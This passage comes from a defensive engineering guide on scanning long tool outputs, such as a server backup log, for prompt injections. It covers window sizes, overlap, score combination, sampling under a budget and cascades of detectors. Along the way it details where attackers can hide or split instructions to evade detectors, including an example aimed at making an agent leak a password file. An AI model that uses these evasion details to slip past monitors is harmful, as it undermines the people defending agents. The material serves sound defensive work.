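Language also made a difference. Injections that used languages other than English had the lowest average balanced accuracy of the 11 types, at 76%, while attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions had the highest, at 85%. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean catching 52% of the attacks with no false alarms, or 62% with false alarms on a tenth of harmless pages. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, however, did as well on non-English injections as on any other type, scoring 66%. A company that handles text in several languages should measure its detector in each of them.

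Zhang and colleagues also trained their own detector, whose design is covered in "Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a part". They measured its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 0.905 in the standard test and 0.863 on attack types left out of training, but only 0.788 on placements left out of training. A detector's results on web pages may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles log lines or database records, which have a different structure.

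### Places in the backup log

A server log adds new lines at the end, so where an outsider's text appears depends on when the server received it. Someone who can send requests all day can put text almost anywhere in the log. The first and last windows together hold 1,024 tokens, about 0.5% of the total. An outsider could also split an instruction across several lines (see "Dividing a long output into windows").

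| Place in the log | Who can write there | Would a scan of the first and last windows cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up messages in the first lines | The server's own software | Yes |
| Web addresses and browser names in request lines | Anyone who can send the server a request | Only requests in the first or last 512 tokens |
| User names in failed logins | Anyone who can reach the login page | Only logins in the first or last 512 tokens |
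| File names that the backup program lists halfway through the log | Anyone who can upload or name a file on the server | No |
| Error messages that quote rejected input | Anyone whose input the server rejects | Only errors in the first or last 512 tokens |
| The last lines before the agent reads the log | Anyone whose request arrives just before | Yes, for the last 512 tokens |
| Encoded text in any of these fields | Anyone who can write to the field | Only near the start or end, and the detector may not recognise it |
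| An older log file that the agent opens next | The same people as for the current log | No, because it arrives as a separate tool output |

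## Dividing a long output into windows

To scan the whole backup log, a scanner has to cut 200,000 tokens into pieces of at most 512 and then turn several hundred scores into one verdict. This takes five steps:

1. Normalise the text, for instance by decoding common formats and removing invisible characters.
2. Convert it to tokens with the detector's own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens for that model.
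3. Cut the sequence of tokens into windows.
4. Score each window.
5. Combine the scores.

Steps 3 and 5 involve the most choices, but a mistake in the first two can leave text unscanned without causing an error.

### Before the cut

Normalisation makes the text more like the detector's training data. For example, DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a wrapper for Meta's Prompt Guard, first removes spaces that break up larger tokens, because the model could misclassify text that contains them. The scanner should also record each token's position in the original text, so that when a window scores high, the software can find which lines of the log to remove or mark.

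Cutting by characters, at about four per token, avoids running the tokeniser but can produce pieces that exceed the token limit. Two popular text-splitting libraries count characters by default. Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) tested both in *ChunkRank*, using 500 long documents and a limit of 6,000 tokens per piece. About 0.6% of the pieces were too long, the largest by 23%. Lowering the character limit until no piece was too long left an average of 61% of the token limit unused and nearly doubled the number of pieces. Errors are much larger in other writing systems. A character limit that is safe for 6,000 tokens of English allows about 20,000 tokens of Japanese.

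If the detector truncates its input, it drops the end of every oversized piece. Pieces of logs are more likely to be oversized because timestamps, addresses and identifiers take more tokens than ordinary words. If the backup log averages three characters per token, cutting it every 2,048 characters produces pieces of about 683 tokens, and the detector skips the last quarter of each one.

Even with an exact token count, windows need to be slightly smaller than the classifier's limit. Most classifiers add a marker at the start and end of the text, so a 512-token limit often leaves room for only 510 tokens of log. The examples below ignore those two tokens.

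### Four ways to cut

| Method | Windows for the log | When a window contains the whole 120-token instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | Only if the instruction starts in the first 393 tokens |
| Separate chunks, end to end | 391 | At 77% of positions |
| Overlapping windows, stride 393 | 509 | Always |
| Whole log lines, packed into windows | About 407, if a line averages 40 tokens | Whenever the instruction is within one line |

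Truncation is hard to notice from the results. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured its effect on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and reads at most 512 tokens. They built long documents in which one short passage determined the answer. When that passage was past the cut-off, the model answered 26.4% of questions correctly, about the same as random guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when it had read the passage. Truncation works the same way in an injection detector, although Laya isn't one.

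Non-overlapping windows cover the whole log, but a boundary splits the instruction at 119 of every 512 possible starting positions, or 23%. One of the two windows still contains at least 60 of the instruction's 120 tokens, so the detector may catch it.

### How much overlap is enough

Overlap guarantees that some window contains the whole instruction. Let m be the length of the instruction in tokens, and suppose that it is unbroken, with no other text in between. A window of W tokens contains all of it if it starts at any of the window's first W − m + 1 positions. If it starts one token later, its end falls outside the window, so the next window has to start there at the latest. The rule is therefore

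S ≤ W − m + 1.

With W = 512 and m = 120, the stride can be at most 393. At that stride, neighbouring windows share 119 tokens, and covering the log takes 509 windows instead of 391, about 30% more. With the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the cost of a scan rises from 0.8 to 1.0 cents, and scanning the windows one at a time takes 47 seconds instead of 36.

The same rule gives the longest instruction that a given stride always keeps whole, which is W − S + 1 tokens.

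| Stride | Windows for the log | Extra work | Longest instruction always whole in some window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 391 | None | 1 token |
| 448 | 447 | 14% | 65 tokens |
| 393 | 509 | 30% | 120 tokens |
| 256 | 781 | 100% | 257 tokens |
| 128 | 1,560 | 299% | 385 tokens |

In practice, a builder doesn't know m, but can reasonably set it by running the detector's tokeniser over the injections in public benchmarks and in their own tests, then choosing a length that covers nearly all of them. Planning for 200 tokens instead of 120 would take 639 windows.

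Setting m too low weakens the guarantee gradually. With a stride of 393 and an instruction of 300 tokens, a window contains the whole instruction at 54% of starting positions. At the others, some window still holds at least 210 of its tokens, or 70%. When an instruction of L tokens is too long for the guarantee but still fits in a window, the largest part is at least (W − S + L) / 2 tokens. Whether 70% of an instruction is enough for the detector depends on which words are missing, so the builder should also test some split instructions.

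### The last window

The log's length is rarely a whole number of strides, so the last window is usually shorter than the rest. A common mistake is to stop when fewer than 512 tokens remain. This leaves the last 320 tokens of the log unscanned with separate chunks, and the last 237 with a stride of 393. Anyone can put text there by sending a request just before the agent reads the log.

The scanner can score the short remainder as it is, but a fragment of a few tokens may get an erratic score. It is better to move the last window back so that it ends at the last token of the text. This takes the same number of windows and keeps the overlap guarantee. In Python, the starting positions are:

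```
last = max(L - W, 0)
starts = list(range(0, last, S)) + [last]
```

This gives 509 positions for the log, the last of which is 199,488. A text shorter than one window gets a single position, 0.

### Cutting at lines and records

In many tool outputs, each outsider's text is in its own record, such as a log line, a review or a calendar event. If the scanner fills each window with whole records, an instruction within a single record stays whole even if the windows don't overlap. This leaves some empty space at the end of each window. With lines of 40 tokens, the empty space averages roughly half a line, which gives the 407 windows in the earlier table.

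An instruction can also span several lines, so the scanner can start each window with the last few lines of the previous one, repeating enough of them to reach m − 1 tokens. A record longer than the window needs to be split into ordinary overlapping windows.

The scanner should cut structured data between records, using a proper parser to find them. If it looks for line breaks or full stops instead, the outsider who wrote the text influences where the cuts fall. Cutting between records also lets the scanner repeat labels, such as a table's column names, at the top of every window.

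Splitting at sentence boundaries suits emails and articles, where a window that starts in the middle of a sentence can be harder to classify. It is less reliable for tool outputs such as logs and database rows, which often have no sentences.

### Combining the scores

The score of the whole output is usually the highest score of any window. The table shows why for a log of 509 windows, where the window with the injected instruction scores 0.97 and every other window scores 0.01.

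| Rule | Harmless log | Log with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Average of all scores | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Average of the five highest | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1 minus the product of (1 − score) | 0.994 | 0.9998 |

The average barely changes, because 508 harmless windows outweigh the injected one. The last rule treats each score as an independent probability that its window contains an injection. Even for a harmless log, 509 small probabilities combine into near certainty that there is an injection somewhere. Detector scores are rarely accurate enough as probabilities for this rule to work on long outputs.

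Using the highest window score causes more false alarms as the number of windows grows (see "Setting thresholds and testing the scanner"). One remedy is to flag the log only if two neighbouring windows score high. For a genuine instruction to appear whole in two windows, the stride must fall to 196, half of W − m + 1. This takes 1,019 windows, twice as many as before, and instructions near the very start or end of the log may still appear whole in only one. Neighbouring windows would also share 62% of their text, so a harmless line that triggers one will often trigger the other.

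A builder could instead train a small model to combine the window scores, using the few highest and their positions. That requires many labeled long outputs, which most builders don't have. Until they do, using the highest score is the sensible choice. The scanner should also store the other scores, since they show where in the output the suspicious text is.

### What released detectors do

Only four of the fifteen detectors that Liu compared split long inputs. The table applies their settings to the backup log, along with the settings in F5's *Prompt Guard* documentation, which describes an add-on for F5's AI gateway.

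| Detector | Long-input setting | Share of the log scored | Longest instruction always whole in some window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (three models), JasperLS, TestSavant-L, PIGuard, Prismor | First 512 tokens | 0.26% | None after the cut-off |
| Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs, Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | First 2,048 tokens | 1.0% | None after the cut-off |
| Prompt Guard 1 and both Prompt Guard 2 models | Separate 512-token segments | 100%, in 391 windows | 1 token |
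| Sheltron | 1,024-token windows, stride 768 | 100%, in 261 windows | 257 tokens |
| F5's Prompt Guard add-on | 512-token windows, stride 256 by default | 100%, in 781 windows | 257 tokens |

Liu took the highest window score for Prompt Guard and Sheltron, as DragonHPC's wrapper does.

A builder doesn't have to accept these defaults. Any of the truncating detectors can scan the whole log if the builder's software first splits the text into windows and calls the detector on each one. The software should cut only the text and leave any chat template around it intact. Prismor, a small generative model, needs its input inside such a template, but its documented setting truncates the filled template at 512 tokens. On long inputs, this removes the ending that prompts the model to answer. Liu shortened the text instead and kept the template whole.

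F5 lets the user choose windows of 32 to 512 tokens and any overlap smaller than the window. It gives the usual reason for overlap, catching an injection at the edge of a window, and warns that too much overlap repeats work without improving detection. F5 labels the add-on experimental and says not to use it in production, so its defaults are only a starting point. Half-window overlap is also used in other kinds of text classification. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier for evasive answers with the same window and stride. By the overlap rule, half a window is more overlap than is needed to catch a 120-token instruction.

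F5's add-on scores windows in batches, and DragonHPC puts up to 16 in each batch by default. At that size, the log's 509 windows make 32 batches.

### Long windows or short ones

Newer detectors can take windows of 2,048 tokens or more. The table shows how window length affects a scan of the log when neighboring windows overlap just enough for one of them to contain the whole 120-token instruction.

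| Window | Number of windows | Tokens processed | Share of the window that the instruction fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,459 | 374,000 | 47% |
| 512 | 509 | 261,000 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 221 | 226,000 | 12% |
| 2,048 | 104 | 213,000 | 6% |
| 8,192 | 25 | 205,000 | 1.5% |

Longer windows repeat fewer tokens in overlaps and give the detector more context. For example, a repair command in the log looks less suspicious next to the backup program's error message. But processing fewer tokens doesn't always take less time, because part of the computation compares every token in a window with every other. For a batch of eight full windows, Khan and T measured 206 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 2,971 at 4,096, which is about 14 times as long for windows 8 times the length.

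The other drawback is dilution, where a short instruction affects the score less because so much harmless text surrounds it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes this in a detector that converts a text into a single vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with the vectors of known examples. In prompts of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, one unsafe sentence barely changes the vector. The adapted detector instead scores windows of about 256 tokens, with an overlap of 64. When checking an answer against a long passage, it also includes the question and answer in each window to keep that context.

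Khan and T's results suggest that training matters as much as window length. Laya as released answered 60% of questions correctly when the decisive passage came first, but only 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate came before it. Enlarging its window from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, while scanning the documents in 312-token windows raised it by 11.9 points. A version that Khan and T trained on long documents gained 21.6 points from the larger window. The benefit of that training was largest when the surrounding text was boilerplate of the kind used in training, about half as large with encyclopaedia sentences, and absent with text from other classification tasks. A detector trained on long web pages may likewise gain little from long windows when it scans logs.

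There is less evidence on injection detectors. Liu and colleagues ran nine detectors on LongPIBench's documents, and most either flagged a large share of the harmless documents or missed many of the injected ones. They also tried splitting the documents into segments of various sizes and flagging a document if any segment scored high. This did not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed injections, so changing the window length alone is unlikely to fix a weak detector.

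The most direct test of length is a master's thesis, *LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy* (Prudnikovas, 2025), which placed about 1,000 injections in the middle of news pages of different lengths and asked language models to judge whether the text contained an injection. Of the two prompts tested, the one that repeated the question after the text did better overall, and the table shows three models' accuracy with that prompt.

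| Added text | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 54% | 50% |
| 838 tokens | 98% | 92% | 53% |
| 4,826 tokens | 96% | 32% | 51% |
| 10,455 tokens | 99% | 94% | 26% |
| 50,263 tokens | 98% | Not tested | 4% |

Accuracy didn't fall steadily with length. GPT-4.1 did about as well at 50,000 tokens as at any other length, while Ministral, by far the smallest of the three, missed nearly everything. The swings in Mistral Large's accuracy probably have little to do with length, because Prudnikovas used a single page for each length and the pages differed in content. The test also included only three harmless texts, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 99.7%. The results are still a reason not to give a small judge very long windows in order to make fewer calls.

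For a small classifier, the safest window length to start with is the length of its training examples. The builder can then test several window lengths by placing the same injections in harmless log text and comparing detection rates at the same number of false alarms per output.

### Instructions spread over several windows

The overlap rule relies on the instruction being unbroken. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found in *Prompt Overflow* (2026) that detectors that score windows separately can miss an instruction whose parts lie in different windows, even when the windows overlap.

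Splitting a text causes the same problem in ordinary question answering. Nautiyal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that required facts from more than one place in a document. It answered 55.1% correctly when it read the whole document at once and 34.6% when it read 256-token pieces separately. Splitting the documents into larger pieces made no significant difference on questions whose answer was in a single passage.

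One defence is to follow the windowed scan with a judge that reads the whole output, or as much of it as fits, in a single request. For the backup log, this costs about $0.10 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The judge has to be good at reading long texts, and Ministral's results show that a small model may not be. The builder can make the task easier by giving the judge only the fields that outsiders can write to, such as user names, file names and request lines, in their original order. This text is much shorter than the log, so parts that were thousands of tokens apart may fit in one window. "Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a part" covers when a second look is worth the cost.

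The other defence is to limit what the agent may do after it has read text from outsiders. The agent in the backup example needs to read files and report the cause of the failure. It doesn't need to send files to outside addresses, so the software can block that action or ask the user to approve it. Then even an instruction that gets past every detector can't make the agent send the password file.

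## Choosing which windows to scan when the budget does not cover all

Suppose the user wants an answer from the backup log within a few seconds, and the scanner has one GPU. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model can score 40 windows in 3.7 seconds when it takes them one at a time. The log has 391 windows, so the scanner has to choose which tenth of them to score. A builder faces the same choice if they use Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and want to spend 9 cents on the log instead of 86, because they can then afford to scan only 5 of the log's 50 long windows.

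The examples below use separate windows laid end to end and assume that one window holds the whole instruction.

### Six selection rules

Each rule in the table scans about 40 windows, which costs roughly $0.0008 at Groq's price. The last rule also needs a parser for the log's format.

| Rule | Which windows | Best use | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First windows only | Windows 1 to 40 | The agent's software also cuts the output at about 20,000 tokens | The last 90% of the log |
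| First and last windows | 20 at each end | Outsiders can write only near the ends | The middle 90% |
| Evenly spaced | Every tenth window | The injected text continues or repeats over more than about 5,000 tokens | The same 351 windows every time |
| Uniformly random | Any 40, drawn by lot | The instruction could be anywhere | Long stretches that the draw happens to skip |
| Random within each section or record | One from each of 40 blocks of nine or ten windows | The output has many sections of similar length | Long records, if every record gets one scan |
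| Weighted towards outsiders' fields | Mostly windows of text that outsiders can write | The output is structured and the builder knows who writes each field | Fields that the builder wrongly trusts |

A uniform draw often leaves large gaps. It misses any given run of ten neighbouring windows about a third of the time. Drawing one window from each block of ten limits the gaps, because any 19 neighbouring windows then include at least one that the scanner reads. When the blocks are records of unequal length, the scanner should allocate its windows in proportion to length. If it instead reads one window per record, it has only a 3% chance of reading an instruction in a review 30 windows long.

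Weighting by field can raise coverage far more than the other rules, but the software first has to extract the fields that contain outsiders' text and cut them into their own windows. Otherwise, nearly every window in a server log would include some of that text, in a request line or a file name. If outsiders' text makes up a fifth of the log, it fills 79 windows, so a budget of 40 scans covers about half of them and double that budget would cover them all. A few scans are worth reserving for the remaining text, in case an outsider can write to a field that the builder thought was safe.

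### Truncation in LLM Guard

LLM Guard, an open-source scanning library from Protect AI, can skip part of a long text, and no setting obviously controls this. Its injection scanner has a match type option, and Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* documentation page suggests that changing it may improve accuracy on longer prompts. The page shows only one value, FULL, and doesn't explain what happens to text beyond the detector's limit.

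Protect AI's *Changelog* shows that version 0.3.1, from November 2023, began truncating long prompts to the model's maximum length. A later version added sentence matching, with a warning that it would be slower, and version 0.3.12 added "more match types" without naming them. A builder has to read the definition of MatchType in the installed version to find out which part of a long input each setting scans.

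There is little reason to choose LLM Guard for a new scanner. Cankurt notes in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI no longer maintains the library or its models. The detector on the documentation page also does badly on tool outputs. Liu found that it flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 0.5% of injected outputs, which is too few for any choice of windows to make up for.

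### The chance of catching one instruction

Suppose the scanner picks k of n windows uniformly at random, and one of the n contains the instruction. Every window is equally likely to be among the k, so the scanner picks the right one with probability k/n. If the detector then flags that window with probability t, the chance of catching the instruction is

(k / n) × t.

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% of injected AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test, so 0.7 is a reasonable value of t for explicit attacks. With k = 40 and n = 391, the scanner would catch the instruction in about 7% of logs.

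Even that is probably optimistic. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless outputs he used to measure false alarms, and took fixed attack texts from public benchmarks. He describes his detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who adapts to a detector would lower them. The same model caught 57.9% of injected outputs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, but 10.4% on BIPIA. At the BIPIA rate, scanning 40 windows would catch the instruction 1% of the time.

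The value of t can also depend on where in the window the instruction falls. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained detectors on texts with injections only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end. Each detector worked well at the position it was trained on, but accuracy dropped sharply at other positions, especially for the detectors trained on the start or the end. A window boundary can fall anywhere relative to the instruction, so a builder should measure t with the instruction at many places in the window.

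A better detector doesn't help much at this budget. Horizon-Labs, which led Liu's comparison on both agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% of injected outputs on AgentDojo. At that rate, the chance of catching an injection in the log would rise from 7% to 8%. Even a perfect detector would reach only 10%, because the other 351 windows would go unscanned.

| Windows scanned | Time with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, one at a time | Chance of catching the instruction (t = 0.7) |
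|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.7 s | 7% |
| 100 | 9.2 s | 18% |
| 200 | 18 s | 36% |
| 280 | 26 s | 50% |
| 391 | 36 s | 70% |

The chance of finding a single injection rises in direct proportion to the number of windows scanned, because the scanner has to read the part of the text that contains it. Opinion polls get good results from tiny samples because they only estimate how common something is.

Sampling works better when the instruction appears more than once. If w windows each contain a copy, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

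1 − (1 − (k / n) × t)^w.

For the log, this gives a chance of 14% with two copies, 31% with five and 52% with ten. The formula assumes that the detector's results on the copies are independent, which is doubtful when the copies have the same wording. If the detector either recognises all of them or misses all of them, the chance is 47% with ten copies and cannot exceed 70% with any number.

### When an outsider chooses the position

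The k/n result holds wherever the instruction is, as long as the scanner picks its windows at random. A fixed rule does much worse against an attacker who knows it. If the scanner always reads the first 20 and last 20 windows, it will never find an instruction in the middle. Any fixed rule that skips some windows has the same weakness, including one that reads every tenth window from the top.

Some attackers will probably choose deliberately where in the output to place an injection. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns both what to write and where to put it. Keeping the window-selection rule secret offers limited protection, because an outsider may find it in open-source code or work it out from which attempts succeed.

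Random selection avoids this weakness, but no rule can guarantee a better chance than k/n. To see why, let p₁ be the probability that the rule scans window 1, p₂ the probability that it scans window 2, and so on. The rule scans k windows every time, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of scanned windows, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = k.

The average probability is therefore k/n, and the smallest is at most that. An outsider who knows the rule can put the instruction in the window with the smallest probability, where the chance of catching it is at most (k/n) × t. Uniform random selection reaches this limit because it gives every window a probability of k/n.

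If the scanner picks k of the n windows uniformly at random, it has a k/n chance of scanning the one that contains the injection, wherever the attacker puts it. No other rule for choosing k windows improves on that chance when the attacker also picks a window uniformly at random.

For the log, k/n is 10.2%. Drawing one window from each of 40 blocks gives every window at least a 10.0% chance of being scanned, which is only slightly lower, and it leaves no long gaps. Sampling one window per block is therefore the better default when the builder knows nothing about who wrote which part. Reading every tenth window is also safe against an attacker who knows the rule if the scanner picks the starting window at random from the first ten, because every window then has a 10% chance of being scanned.

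Choosing windows at random works only if outsiders can't predict the random numbers. The scanner should draw them from the operating system's secure generator after the tool has returned its output. If it derives them from the text or the web address, someone who knows the code can calculate which windows it will skip.

The proof also assumes that the scanner chooses windows without looking at them first. Checking the whole text with a method that uses little of the budget can make the scanner more likely to pick the window with the instruction. The section "Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a part" covers this approach.

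### Positions where the agent is more likely to follow an instruction

An injected instruction does no harm if the agent ignores it, so it makes sense to scan more heavily where the agent is most likely to follow one. The evidence on which positions those are varies between models and tasks. In LongPIBench's code-review task, instructions at the end were most effective. *ToolHazard* (2026) likewise found that attacks succeeded more often in later fields of a tool's response, and it recommends that defences take position into account.

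*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which tests attacks that try to plant content in an agent's long-term memory, found almost the reverse. In one of its two sets of documents, attacks on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 53% to 61% of the time inside the body of a document, but only 3% to 6% of the time at the very start or end. For an agent like this, scanning the first and last windows would check the places where an attack is least likely to work. GPT-5.5 followed only 3% to 8% of the attacks on the same documents, wherever they appeared. Both models ran with a defence against injections, which may have affected the pattern. A builder therefore has to measure these rates on their own agent and the kind of output they plan to scan.

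Once the rates are known, they can guide the scan. Let o be the probability that the agent follows an instruction in a given window, and p the probability that the scanner scans that window. If the software removes any window that the detector flags, the chance that an attack there succeeds is

o × (1 − p × t).

The outsider will choose the window where this value is largest. To reduce that maximum, the scanner should move scans from safer windows to riskier ones until the value is the same in both.

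In a hypothetical example, an output has 100 windows. The agent follows an instruction 60% of the time if it appears in one of 10 windows, and 20% of the time if it appears in one of the other 90. The budget covers 20 windows, and the detector is perfect, so t = 1.

| How the scanner spends its 20 scans | Attack success in the 10 risky windows | Attack success in the other 90 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
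| Uniformly, p = 0.2 everywhere | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| All 10 risky windows and 10 of the others | 0 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| p = 0.714 for risky windows, 0.143 for the others | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

To find the best probabilities, call the equal success rate v. With t = 1, each window needs p = 1 − v/o. The probabilities have to add up to 20, so

10 × (1 − v/0.6) + 90 × (1 − v/0.2) = 20,

which gives v = 0.171. Scanning all the risky windows is nearly as good and easier to program. So is drawing 7 of the 10 risky windows and 13 of the others, which has a worst case of 0.18.

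When the detector is weaker, the best plan concentrates even more on the risky windows. With t = 0.7, it scans each risky window with probability 0.99 and each of the others with probability 0.11. Its worst case is 0.184, compared with 0.516 for uniform sampling.

The weights may be wrong, but in this example getting them wrong does little harm. Suppose the builder has them backwards, and the agent actually follows 60% of instructions in the 90 windows and 20% in the 10. With a perfect detector, the weighted plan then has a worst case of 0.514, compared with 0.48 for uniform sampling. The harm is limited because every window still has some chance of being scanned. If the scanner read only the 10 windows the builder believed to be risky, the worst case would be 0.6.

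When there are many different weights, a short function can draw the windows. It takes a list of probabilities, none above 1, that add up to the number of scans:

```
import secrets

def choose(p):
    point = secrets.SystemRandom().random()
    total, chosen = 0.0, []
    for i, x in enumerate(p):
        if total <= point < total + x:
            chosen.append(i)
            point += 1
        total += x
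    return chosen
```

The function lays the windows end to end on a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the windows that fall at points one unit apart, starting from a random point. This scans each window with its intended probability and keeps the number of scans within the budget. When the probabilities are equal, the chosen windows are evenly spaced.

The same reasoning applies to a budget shared between several tool outputs. *ToolHazard* found that attacks were more effective when the agent first encountered them early in a task. If that holds for the builder's own agent, the outputs of the first few tool calls should get more than an equal share of the scans.

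### Repeated attempts

An outsider can often try more than once, for example by sending requests to the server every night. Suppose there are r attempts in separate outputs, and the scanner scans each one with probability p, independently of the rest. It scans all of them with probability p^r, so the chance that at least one reaches the agent unscanned is

1 − p^r.

| Chance of scanning each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
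|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

Even at 90% coverage, an attacker who tries ten times will probably get at least one unscanned instruction to the agent. Determined attackers may try far more often. In the public competition mentioned earlier, participants averaged more than 580 attempts each.

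Even scanning every window can miss injections, because the detector makes mistakes. Multiplying p by t, the probability that the detector catches an injection it scans, accounts for these misses. With full coverage and t = 0.7, a scanner still misses at least one of five independent attempts 83% of the time.

Repetition also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. When the scanner reads 40 of the log's 391 windows, the first flag comes on the 14th attempt on average, after 13 have already passed. That is too late if one success is enough to leak the password file. The extra chances help more against a campaign that plants the same text in many places. If a company's agents read 100 logs with the same instruction, the scanner is almost certain to score at least one copy. If the detector flags that copy, ordinary text search can find the other 99 with almost no compute.

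Reading the same text repeatedly helps more, because the scanner can reuse its stored scores and draw only from windows it hasn't scored. At 40 windows per reading, it would finish a page as long as the log on the tenth reading, though earlier readers face more risk because some windows are still unscanned.

### Sampling network packets

Network engineers have studied a similar problem. Data crosses a network in small packets, and inspecting every packet on every link takes a lot of computation. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003), a paper from Bell Labs, treats the choice of what to inspect as a game. The operator decides how much traffic to sample on each link, within a total budget, and the intruder picks the path with the lowest chance of detection.

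Two later papers model a stronger intruder. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Detect Network Intrusions* (2006) considers several malicious machines that cooperate against one victim. *Game theoretic models for detecting network intrusions* (2008) adds a well-informed intruder who splits an attack across multiple packets to make it more likely to succeed.

The basic approach carries over to tool outputs. The defender has a fixed number of inspections, the attacker chooses where to place the injection, and the defender should plan for the attacker's best choice. The case of cooperating intruders also carries over, since several outsiders can write to the same log and one budget has to cover them all.

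Sampling network packets differs from scanning windows mainly because a packet crosses several links on its way to the target, so the operator has several chances to inspect it. Sometimes all paths pass through the same few links, and sampling there covers every path. An instruction in a log usually sits in one window, so the scanner must read that window to find it. Splitting an attack also poses a different problem in text, because each part of an instruction may look harmless by itself even when the scanner reads it.

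No one appears to have published a test of window sampling for prompt injection. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) is the closest work, but its method chooses which detectors to run on an input, not which parts of the input to scan. It keeps short records of earlier examples and uses those similar to the input to predict which detectors will be right. The original texts of those examples average about 535 tokens, roughly the size of one of the log's windows, so there is little need to choose between windows.

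A builder can work out k/n from how the scanner selects its windows. The builder has to measure the detection rate t and how often the agent follows instructions in each position, using outputs as long as the ones the agent will read.

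## Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a part

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every window and uses the scores to choose which windows a more expensive detector should read, whereas a random draw ignores what the windows contain. For the backup log, a cascade can cut the cost of using Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge from 86 cents to about 9 cents.

### The steps of a cascade

1. Ordinary code searches the whole text for known attack phrases, invisible characters and long encoded strings.
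2. A small classifier scores every window, whether or not it matched a rule.
3. A judge reads the user's request together with each window that matched a rule or scored above a low threshold.
4. The scanner flags the output if the judge finds an injected instruction in any of these windows.

Pattern rules use almost no compute and work well against copied attacks, which are common on the web. Harmless articles quote the same phrases, so a match should send the window to the judge without blocking it.

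The threshold in step 3 can be much lower than for a classifier that decides alone, perhaps 0.05 instead of 0.5, because a false alarm at this stage adds only one judge call. The builder can set the threshold by scoring harmless logs and picking the value that 5% of their windows exceed.

The judge can settle cases that the classifier can't, because its input includes the user's request. It can also read the windows on either side. With a stride of 393 tokens, the three windows span 1,298 tokens, and adding the two neighbours roughly doubles the price of each call.

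### What a cascade costs and what it misses

If c₁ is the cost of the classifier per window, c₂ the cost of the judge per window and q the share of windows passed on, the expected cost per window is

c₁ + q × c₂.

Checking a window with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model costs about $0.00002 (c₁). Using Claude Opus 5.5 to judge a 512-token window with 300 tokens of instructions costs $0.0032. If 5% of windows go to the judge (q = 5%), the average cost is $0.00018 per window, or about 9 cents for the log's 509 overlapping windows.

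| Share passed on | Windows judged | Total with Claude Opus 5.5 | Total with Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | $0.03 | $0.011 |
| 5% | 25 | $0.09 | $0.012 |
| 20% | 102 | $0.34 | $0.019 |
| No classifier, judge reads 509 short windows | 509 | $1.65 | $0.041 |
| No classifier, judge reads 50 long windows | All | $0.86 | $0.022 |

With Opus, the cascade is cheaper than the 50 long windows when q is below about a half. With Haiku, it saves only about a cent, so a builder whose tests show that a small judge is accurate may as well run it on the whole log.

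The cascade still has the delay of its first stage. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes 47 seconds to score 509 windows one at a time, or less with batching. The judge calls can then run in parallel, adding a few seconds.

Let t₁ be the probability that the classifier passes on a window with an instruction, and t₂ the probability that the judge flags such a window. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches the instruction with probability

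t₁ × t₂.

If the classifier flags 90% of injections and the judge catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. A perfect judge would raise that only to 90%, because the judge never reads windows that the classifier scores below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the log's injected instruction scores 0.03, the instruction reaches the agent however good the judge is.

The errors probably aren't independent. If the same camouflaged wording defeats both detectors, the overall rate is higher than the product, up to 90% in this example. False alarms can also overlap, because a legitimate repair command that scores high with the classifier is more likely than other text to trigger the judge.

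Liu's results for PIGuard at its default threshold give an idea of realistic values for t₁. As a first stage, PIGuard would send a fifth of harmless AgentDojo outputs to the judge and still miss more than a quarter of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 is a poor first stage except for explicit overrides. Lowering Prompt Guard 2's threshold would catch some of the attacks it misses, but the builder has to measure how many.

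A second cheap classifier with different training data helps if the scanner sends the judge every window that either classifier scores high. The judge should also read a few random windows that score below the threshold. Reading ten of the remaining 484 gives only a 2% chance of finding a particular injected instruction, but over thousands of logs these samples show what kinds of text the first stage misses.

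### BrowseSafe's detection pipeline

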